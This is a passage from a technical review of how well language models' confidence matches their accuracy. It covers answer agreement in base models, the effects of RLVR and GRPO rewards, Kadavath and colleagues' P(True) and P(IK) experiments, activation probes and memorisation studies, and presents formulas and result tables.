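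$$\ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}\bigr) - a\,\varepsilon\,\tau(c),$$

and the slope of the average loss at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\bigr].$$

If confidence matches accuracy at every level, this slope is zero for every $\tau$. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so no larger correction helps either. If confidence and accuracy differ at some level, a correction that acts only at that level has a nonzero slope, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. A model's answer agreement is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its loss, a property Nakkiran and colleagues call local loss optimality. This is a weak condition, because a model with very little knowledge can meet it.

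*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rescaling argument, but only at a single probability threshold. It also points out that a base model that is calibrated in the paper's sense has to state some falsehoods about arbitrary facts it could not learn, such as birthdays missing from its training data.

### Which steps have a proof

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, but not that real base models satisfy either one. Showing that requires two more steps, and for each they prove only a weaker statement.

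One assumption is that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the model to learn. This can fail even when training minimises the loss perfectly. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. They draw one class evenly from the interval between −3 and 1 and the other from the interval between −1 and 3. In the overlap the true probability is exactly one half, but the best-fitting curve slopes through it and is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression can't represent the correction this needs, but a large neural network can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of the assumption for networks that minimise the loss among all networks of a given size. It doesn't show whether ordinary training gets close enough to the minimum.

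The training data also affect overconfidence. Older image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fit the training examples much better than new ones, and they were often overconfident. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text begins to rise.

The remaining step is to show that the corrections are easy to learn. A language model has to spread a correction to the whole answer over the individual tokens it writes. Let $g$ be the probability that the response will end in the top answer, given the text so far and a candidate next token. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to its old probability times

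$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g.$$

In the 70% example, $e^{\tau}$ is about 0.64. Suppose the top answer to a question is Paris. If the first token is "Paris", $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. With a neutral opening such as "It's", $g$ stays at 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes less likely, "Rome" becomes more likely, and the probability of "It's" is unchanged.

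To apply the correction, the model needs to know at each point how likely it is to end up at its top answer, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities given that likelihood, which shows that the correction is easy to represent but not that the model will learn it in training.

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict their likely answer from a short question. Preference training and RLVR can break this calibration, because neither minimises this kind of loss, whereas instruction tuning does. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its working first, can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the working. The theory allows miscalibration in the last two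 cases but doesn't require it. None of the three predictions explicitly depends on model size.

### Tests on base models and on written-out reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematics datasets, the grade-school GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning. For each question, the researchers measured answer agreement over 50 responses and compared it with whether the most common answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

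Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. In this group, accuracy, used as a stand-in for scale, did not correlate with calibration error. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one Mistral lineage, calibration worsened with DPO but not with instruction tuning.

Writing out their reasoning made the base models underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems, although they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. The post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

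Underconfidence here means that the agreement rate among reasoning traces is lower than the accuracy of the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 traces end in the right answer and the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones. Agreement is 60%, which is the correct estimate of whether one fresh attempt will succeed. It is far too low as an estimate of the most common answer's accuracy, because on GSM8K that answer is almost always right.

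Conversely, when agreement is calibrated, an in-advance forecast that simply repeats it can be overconfident. On questions with 70% agreement, a fresh attempt gives the top answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions, so the attempt gives a correct top answer 49% of the time. It may also give a less common answer that happens to be right, but this adds at most $0.3 \times 0.3$, or 9 percentage points. A single attempt therefore succeeds between 49% and 58% of the time, and a forecast of 70% would be too high.

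Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism. They added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained it to give the model's eventual answer to a GSM8K problem immediately, skipping any written-out reasoning. If the adapter can predict how often the model gives each answer, right or wrong, the model could in principle have predicted this too before answering. Across the five models and three response styles, calibration error was lower when the adapter did better. The result fits the theory, but there are only 15 points, and nearly all those with large errors come from written-out reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about differences among models that answer directly.

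The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

The theory suggests that if a base model can predict its answers to a short question before it writes anything, and its rate of agreement across answers matches its accuracy, then it already has much of the information it needs to forecast its success. It probably doesn't have that information for problems that need long working. Nakkiran and colleagues don't address whether a model can put this information into words.

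### What a binary reward pays for

Standard RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gets an average reward of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a model believes about which answers are correct, abstaining is never its best response under this kind of grading. If wrong answers carried a penalty as large as the reward, as in Barkan and colleagues' work contracts, the model with a 20% chance would do better to abstain.

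Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the binary reward treats a lucky guess the same as a well-grounded answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the common form of RLVR that compares each attempt with its group's average, directly discourages abstaining. If the model guesses correctly in only one of eight attempts, the average reward is 1/8. An abstention in that group scores below average, as a wrong answer does, so training makes it less likely. Developers who choose between models by benchmark score add to this pressure, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong.

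Stated confidence earns nothing under this reward. Suppose a model writes a confidence $q$ after its answer $y$, and training rewards only the answer. By the time the model writes $q$, its reward is already settled, so 10% and 99% pay the same. If $A(y)$ is the reward relative to the average and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, the direct update to the probabilities of the different numbers averages out to zero:

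$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(q \mid x, y)\bigr] = A(y)\,\nabla \sum_{q} \pi(q \mid x, y) = 0.$$

A forecast written before the attempt differs slightly because it could affect the attempt. If writing "95%" led to more careful work, training would favour writing it, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to guess, but it doesn't encourage the model to report honestly how likely the guess is to be right. It doesn't push the model towards overconfidence either. Training can still shift the probabilities the model states, since the same weights produce both these and the answers, but the incentives alone don't determine the direction of the shift.

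### Does the reward force a model onto one response?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a stronger claim, that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR. Their first proposition concerns mode collapse, the concentration of a model's probability on very few responses. For a prompt $x$ with a set $\mathcal{Y}^{+}$ of correct responses, the expected reward is

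$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^{+}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

According to the proposition, without a term that rewards variety, any optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response. The proof is that $J$ is linear, and a linear function over a set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has probability 1.

But the maximum need not lie only at a corner. If two responses are correct, a model earns 1 whether it always gives the first or gives each half the time. The longer proof in Ma and colleagues' appendix derives that every distribution over correct responses is optimal, and reaches its conclusion only by restricting attention to the corners. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) correctly states, as a theorem, that the reward does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct responses. The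 proposition therefore shows only that a collapsed optimum exists.

Training might still tend towards the collapsed ones. Lochab and colleagues calculate how GRPO changes the balance between two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ in one update with $K$ attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K\, \bigl(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A^{+}$ is the advantage that all correct attempts share. If the model uses one method half the time and another a tenth of the time, eight attempts will include, on average, four of the first and fewer than one of the second. Each correct attempt gets the same reinforcement, so the common method gains more. Once a method's probability is far below $1/K$, it rarely appears and can't recover. In a toy model with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on the one that was most likely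 at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, it concentrated on an arbitrary one.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO and two related algorithms. They group responses into strategies, which are sets of responses whose probabilities rise or fall together during training updates. Under assumptions that include a very small learning rate and long responses, they prove that, with high probability, training moves most of the model's probability on a question to one strategy. In both results, the cause is how training proceeds, not which behavior is optimal under the reward.

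Neither result is yet a theory of overconfidence. At every optimum of $J$, collapsed or not, the model always answers that prompt correctly, so full confidence is justified. GRPO also never directly strengthens a wrong answer relative to a right one. If all attempts at a problem fail, their rewards all equal the group average and GRPO makes no update. Overconfident errors must come from habits that the model carries over from problems it solves to problems it doesn't. Ma and colleagues suggest that a sharply peaked distribution persists when the prompt changes slightly, while the correct answer can change abruptly. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how far the effect extends. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers new questions from the same distribution, but a model can follow the same strategy every time and still reach different final answers.

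### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues' second proposition is that in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy works against calibration. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to each response. Write $C$ for the average of $\phi$ on a prompt and $A$ for the accuracy. The calibration loss $\ell(C, A)$ penalises the gap between them. Assuming that correct responses tend to have higher confidence, Ma and colleagues find that the inner product of the two directions of improvement is

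$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

which is negative when $C$ exceeds $A$. The intuition is that training for accuracy favours correct responses, these have higher confidence, and so average confidence rises when it ought to fall.

The derivation leaves something out. Accuracy appears inside the calibration loss, and it rises too, but the proof treats it as fixed. Take a model that is right half the time, with a confidence of 1.0 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.90, so it is overconfident by 0.40. If accuracy rises to 0.6, average confidence rises to 0.92, and overconfidence falls to 0.32. Using squared error, $\ell = (C - A)^2$, and letting accuracy vary, the inner product becomes

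$$2\,(C - A)\,A(1 - A)\,\bigl[1 - (\phi_1 - \phi_0)\bigr],$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ are the average confidence in correct and wrong responses. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict disappears. (Both formulas are exact only if training can change the probability of each response independently, which a real network can't quite do.)

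Calibration and accuracy can still conflict in a narrower case, when a developer adds a calibration term that treats measured accuracy as a constant. The model can then reduce its average confidence by giving more of its low-confidence responses, which are also more often wrong. This happens because $\phi$ is fixed for each response. If the model stated its confidence instead, it could keep the answer and write a lower number. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitable combined reward favours both the best answer and an honest probability for it.

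### From response probabilities to stated confidence

Results also depend on which response probability is measured. Suppose a model always answers correctly, using one of a thousand equally likely wordings. If training narrows these to one, the probability of its full response rises from 0.001 to 1, but its accuracy and the agreement among its answers don't change. Damani and colleagues note that the probability of the final answer's tokens is often inflated, because the model's earlier reasoning has usually already determined the answer.

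A model writes its stated confidence in separate tokens from its answer. Pretraining loss falls when the model writes "I'm 90% sure" about as often as people do in similar contexts, whether or not those people are right 90% of the time. The argument that answer agreement should be calibrated therefore doesn't guarantee that stated confidence will be.

The results on mode collapse do not carry over either, since they concern responses that earn different rewards or displace one another, whereas a binary reward for correctness is the same whatever confidence the model states. The confidence a model states after RLVR may depend more on the habits it had before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence already clusters on a few high values before reinforcement learning begins. Its analysis shows that training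 updates each value in proportion to how often the model writes it. A model that writes "95%" nearly every time rarely tries other values, so even a reward for calibration changes its habits slowly.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, GRPO raised the one-sided calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, from 0.312 to 0.362 for response probabilities but lowered it from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. These figures need caution because a one-sided error can't, by definition, exceed the total, yet 0.362 is higher than the total ECE of 0.248 reported for the same model.

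## Models of different sizes trained the same way

The best-controlled test of size compares models built to differ only in their number of parameters, but other things still change with size. When all the models are trained on the same amount of text, a 52-billion-parameter model takes about 65 times as much computing to train as an 800-million-parameter one. It also answers more questions correctly, which by itself can lower its calibration error.

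Those two sizes are the largest and smallest of the four base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested at Anthropic in 2022, and much of the optimism about scale comes from their results. Except for P(IK), a forecast the models were trained to make, the main experiments measured confidence in an answer already in the prompt. The table shows the formats, using the earlier question about how many divisors 2024 has.

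| Test | What the prompt contains | Probability recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered choice | The question, then "(A) 8", "(B) 12", "(C) 16" | Each letter |
| None of the above | The same, with "none of the above" as the last option | Each letter |
| True or false | The question and one of the options as a proposed answer, then "(A) True", "(B) False" | "(A)" |
| P(True) | The question and an answer the model itself gave, then the same two choices | "(A)" |
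| P(True) with comparisons | The same, preceded by five of the model's own answers, such as 16, 12, 16, 16 and 8 | "(A)" |

### Answers written by people

When answer options were labeled with letters, larger models had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, TruthfulQA, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for language models.

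Calibration depended partly on the prompt format. It was worse in BIG-Bench's own format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full. A letter is a single token, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, also improved calibration. Kadavath and colleagues drew these at random from the test itself, so the examples closely matched the questions that followed.

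Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and made calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty examples instead of five didn't help. The new option requires a model to judge whether any of the other answers is right, rather than only compare them, which is closer to self-assessment.

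The models did better when they judged one option at a time. Kadavath and colleagues gave them the correct answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked whether each was true or false. Calibration again improved with size, and the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But half the answers were correct by design, and a random wrong option may be easy to reject.

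High accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the good calibration, because accuracy and ECE had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks. If a model gave its preferred option the same high probability on every task, its ECE would be lowest on the tasks where it was most accurate, much as Shen found for small models, whose stated confidence was nearly fixed. So the letter probabilities apparently vary with difficulty. But this compares tasks, not model sizes, so higher accuracy could still have contributed to the improvement from one size to the next.

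### Answers written by the model

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) by having each model answer questions from five tasks and then judge its own answers. The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, GSM8K, Lambada (supplying the missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

The judgements mostly improved with size, but their calibration depended heavily on the prompt. With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. On arithmetic, the largest model gave almost all its answers a P(True) above 50%, whether right or wrong. Twenty examples from the task itself improved calibration considerably but improved AUROC less. These examples probably show the model how often answers to this kind of question are right, which could correct its overall level of confidence without helping it tell a right answer from a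 wrong one.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped on the three short-answer tasks, but helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval. The five answers roughly show how much the model's answers agree. In the table's example, 16 appears three times and 12 only once, which is evidence against 12 even if the model can't check the arithmetic.

The Brier score did not always improve with size. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, the smaller models nearly always failed, and a model that fails 98% of the time can score 0.02 just by giving every answer a P(True) of 2%. The small models were well calibrated on these tasks for the same reason.

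*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists calibration through P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, among the abilities that appear only at large scale. It bases this on one of four models, the one with 52 billion parameters, because P(True) outperformed more standard methods only in that model. The survey also describes calibration as whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, but P(True) is measured after the model has answered.

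### Whether judging improves faster than answering

Kadavath and colleagues compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be correct, a rating they call P(True). The gap was wider for larger models, and they concluded that the ability to judge answers improves faster with size than the ability to produce them.

But the gap can widen even if the model gets no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones get a P(True) above 50%, and only those answers are accepted. If the model is right 5% of the time, its accuracy on accepted answers is 17%, which is 12 percentage points above its overall accuracy. If it is right 30% of the time, its accuracy on accepted answers is 63%, a gap of 33 points.

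Better evidence comes from an experiment in which models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Larger judges had higher AUROCs on the same answers, so the mix of answers can't explain their advantage. Answers from smaller models were also easier for judges of every size to evaluate. Larger models therefore have a harder task when they judge their own answers, yet self-evaluation still improved with size.

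Much of this improvement could come from knowing more facts. A model that knows who the third US president was can reject "James Monroe" whether the answer came from itself or from someone else. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) concerns a fact about the world, and that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. Their results are good evidence that larger models are better at checking answers, but much weaker evidence that they are better at predicting success before an attempt.

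### Calibration that barely depends on size

In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the calibration of answer agreement did not improve with size among base models that answered directly. Even the smallest were already well calibrated. A small model that averages 30% agreement and 30% accuracy can be as well calibrated as a large one that averages 80% on both.

The comparison pools several model families and uses accuracy in place of size. This choice matters for the overconfident models, most of which are post-trained, because an overconfident model's calibration error can be at most 1 minus its accuracy, a limit that shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that always repeats the same answer reaches this limit. Apart from the limit's effect, accuracy had little relation to calibration error.

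Measures based on exact wording can become worse predictors of success as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues tested entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over exact responses. On HumanEval, entropy became less informative with size because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

Tests on ordinary text also show little effect of size on calibration. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, analyse the average loss when a model predicts the next token $Y$ from the preceding text $X$. If $q_X$ is the model's prediction and $c(q_X)$ gives the actual frequencies of the tokens that follow when it makes that prediction, the loss is

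$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{unpredictability of text}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q_X)}_{\text{information the model misses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\bigl(c(q_X)\,\|\,q_X\bigr)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

A model that always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would have no calibration error, but it would use none of the information in the context.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then tried to correct the models' probabilities, which should lower the loss if the models are miscalibrated. Going by their figures for Pythia, a series of open base models, the loss falls from about 1.28 bits per byte at 14 million parameters to 0.70 at 12 billion. A simple correction never lowered it by more than about 0.0003 bits per byte. Across 45 models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi series, more flexible corrections still removed less than 0.34% of the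 loss. Nearly all the measurable benefit of size therefore came from using the context better.

A better correction might still reveal errors that these missed. Calibration did improve with size among much smaller models that predict single characters. Correcting their predictions gained between 0.007 and 0.009 bits per byte at 0.8 million parameters, but less than 0.0004 at 170 million.

These findings are compatible with the improvement on lettered questions. Exam questions with lettered options are a small part of ordinary text, so a model can be calibrated on average and still be badly calibrated on them. Since Kadavath and colleagues found that format and examples matter so much, larger models probably did better partly because they could handle the format. P(True) also requires the model to judge whether an answer it is shown is correct. Answer agreement requires only that the model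 spread its probabilities in the right proportions, which a small model could do and still be a bad judge of answers. Neither study applied both measures to the same series of models, so neither tested this explanation.

A model that is calibrated on each next token may still be miscalibrated over a long response. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' uncertainty as they write with their loss on text written by people, which would be equal in a calibrated model. In the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia series, uncertainty was too high and grew as the text went on, because small errors accumulated. With $N$ parameters, the gap shrank roughly as $N^{-0.05}$ for encyclopedia articles and stories, and as $N^{-0.3}$ for code. A model 100 times larger would therefore have a gap about a fifth smaller for prose and three quarters smaller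 for code. Only Pythia has public training details, so models within each of the other series may differ in more than size.

### Self-evaluation and rewording in later models

In more recent tests, self-evaluation improves less consistently with model size. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at self-verification than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but that self-verification did not improve steadily with size across model families. It warns against inferring a scaling law from so few models.

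*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models from different developers. The table gives the P(True) results for the most accurate model and the smallest. MedMCQA is a set of medical entrance exam questions.

| Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Ministral 3 3B accuracy | Ministral 3 3B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
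| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 0.708 | 36.5% | 0.572 |
| MMLU | 55.8% | 0.622 | 34.9% | 0.669 |
| MedMCQA | 42.2% | 0.639 | 20.2% | 0.652 |

GPT-4.1 was far more accurate on all three sets, but its AUROC was higher only on TruthfulQA. The models differ in much more than size, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result. The experiment with judges of different sizes suggests how both results could be true. A larger model is a better judge, but its mistakes are harder to detect, and the balance between these two effects may differ between sets of models.

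In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' confidence stays the same when only the wording changes. They tested ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five families, with known sizes between 7 and 123 billion parameters. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the instructions, counting only versions that led to equivalent answers. Stability is the same calculation across different wordings of one answer. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes than when only its wording does.

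All three improved slightly with size, after adjusting for differences between families, datasets and methods. The trend was often inconsistent, and ECE, Brier score and AUROC also improved less than earlier studies had reported. Robustness to rewording had little room to improve, since it averaged 0.95 for P(True) and 0.99 for stated confidence on SciQ, a set of science questions. A model can also become more robust without becoming better calibrated, because one that always states the same number is perfectly robust. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but an ECE of 0.61, which indicates poor calibration.

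A different limitation of sensitivity is that a perfect in-advance forecast can score zero on it. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that gave each question's exact chance of success, as such a forecast would. Its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero because its estimate for a given question was the same whatever the answer turned out to be.

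## Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

There is good evidence that larger models are calibrated on familiar tasks. The evidence for the common claim that they are overconfident on new tasks is much weaker, partly because "new" has two meanings. A task may be unlike anything in the model's training text, or it may only be unlike the tasks used to train its forecasts. For example, a model may have read a lot of code in pretraining but never been trained to predict which programs it will get right.

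### Forecasts trained on trivia

Kadavath and colleagues tested directly whether forecasts made before answering carry over to new kinds of task. They trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, using 30 sampled answers per question to train its output head, then tested it on arithmetic, LAMBADA's missing-word passages, Python functions from GitHub and GSM8K's word problems. For every task except the Python functions, the prompt included ten solved examples, so these tasks were not entirely new to the model when it made its forecasts.

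They also tried training the model to write out its forecast as a percentage, in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. They hoped examples in the prompt would help it adapt to new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they continued with the output head.

On new trivia questions, the larger models' forecasts were very well calibrated, and the smallest models had the highest calibration error. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's scores on all five tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions together.

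| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After the broader training, only GSM8K still tests transfer, because the other four tasks are then part of the training.

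A head trained only on trivia separated the arithmetic problems the model could do from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928. This was better than its result on trivia itself, perhaps because the arithmetic set mixes very easy sums with harder ones. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC only slightly but cut the Brier score by almost four fifths, so most of the original error was in the size of the probabilities rather than their ranking. On LAMBADA, both the ranking and the probabilities transferred poorly. The head gave nearly every passage a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

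Transfer improved with size. When models were trained only on trivia, AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions generally rose from the smallest model to the largest, and calibration tended to improve too, except on LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K, because the problems were too hard for the others. The trend with size is among the better evidence that in-advance forecasts improve with scale, but the spread of success rates also changes with size, and that alone can change AUROC.

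Forecasts on new tasks were mostly too low, contrary to the common summary that they are too high. On GSM8K, the direction of the error depended on which other tasks the forecasting head was trained on, even with the same base model. The head trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the head trained on four tasks, none of them GSM8K, was overconfident. The overconfident head also forecast better by AUROC and Brier score, though the Brier score is weak evidence because it mostly reflects the many problems that the model failed and rated low.

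Kadavath and colleagues also tested how forecasts changed when they added information to the prompt. The model forecast an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the forecasting head had never trained on prompts with source material. On GSM8K, forecasts generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model but produced lower forecasts than correct hints, and hints copied from a different problem lowered the forecast. The forecasts moved in the right direction, but the experiments don't establish whether the size of the changes was right.

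### Signals in the network before it answers

Training P(IK) changes the whole network, so it can teach a model something about itself that it did not previously represent. A probe leaves the network as it is. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models, the internal numbers that the network computes, at the last token of each question and before any answer. They averaged the activations over questions that the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the averages is a direction, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that direction:

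$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. A high score means that the question resembles, inside the network, questions the model has answered correctly. The score is not a probability, so it can rank questions but can't be overconfident or underconfident.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction on TriviaQA and then tested it on five other datasets: notable people's birth years, the countries cities are in, simple sums, Olympic medal winners, and GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC.

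| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
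| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |

The signal carried over to other factual questions and to simple sums, but hardly at all to the word problems in GSM8K. Since it carried over to sums, mathematics itself can't be the obstacle. A probe trained on GSM8K worked reasonably well on those problems, so the network does have a usable signal for them. The directions learned on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some of them pick up cues specific to one kind of question.

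For comparison, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model using only the question's text, encoded by an OpenAI embedding model. On TriviaQA it beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. On questions about people, cities, sums and medals, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The activations therefore contain information about success that generalises to new subjects better than surface features of the question do. The signal also seems related to behaviour. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions without being invited to, and the probe scored those questions even lower than the ones they answered wrongly.

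Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the signal was strongest and most consistent in the largest model. Averaged over people, cities, sums and medals, the trend is slight, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and between 0.75 and 0.77 for the four smaller ones. Most of the 70-billion-parameter model's advantage comes from Olympic medals, and it ranked fifth of six on notable people. It is also the only model of its size in the study, and the models differ in developer and later training.

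The researchers also asked each model to state its chance of answering each question correctly, which is closer to what a user would see. These stated forecasts were poor, with an average AUROC across all six sets of 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.52 and 0.60 for the rest. Most of Llama's lead comes from simple sums, where its stated forecasts reached 0.913. Without the sums, it averages 0.63, against 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model a tenth of its size. On most factual questions, the networks contained a better forecast than the one they stated.

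Long reasoning may make success harder to predict from the question alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B reasons at high effort, a linear probe predicts whether the majority of five answers will be right with an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76, so they still held some signal in a nonlinear form that the linear probe missed. But when the target was the exact success rate, the neural network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did, so some of the signal may also be lost.

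### Memorised problems and mistaken ability

A model might also judge its ability by whether it remembers a problem, and expect to solve anything similar. Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote 34 problems it considered fully solvable in each of four fields (science, technology, engineering and medicine), and confirmed this judgment in a separate prompt. Kale then made three altered versions of every problem by replacing technical terms with equivalents, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. Experts removed versions that had become harder or inconsistent. The model then had to answer each altered problem or declare it infeasible.

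Kale's main measure is the share of altered problems that the model declared infeasible.

| Model | Science | Medicine | Engineering | Technology | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Kale concludes that the models drew their original confidence from memorised solutions and so overestimated their reasoning ability. The experiment doesn't establish that this caused the instability. Kale did not check whether the original problems appeared in the training data, or run the unaltered problems through the final prompt, which explicitly offers the option of declaring a task infeasible. Some of the reversals may have occurred because the prompt offered that option, or because the experiment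 only used original problems that the same model had already judged favourably twice.

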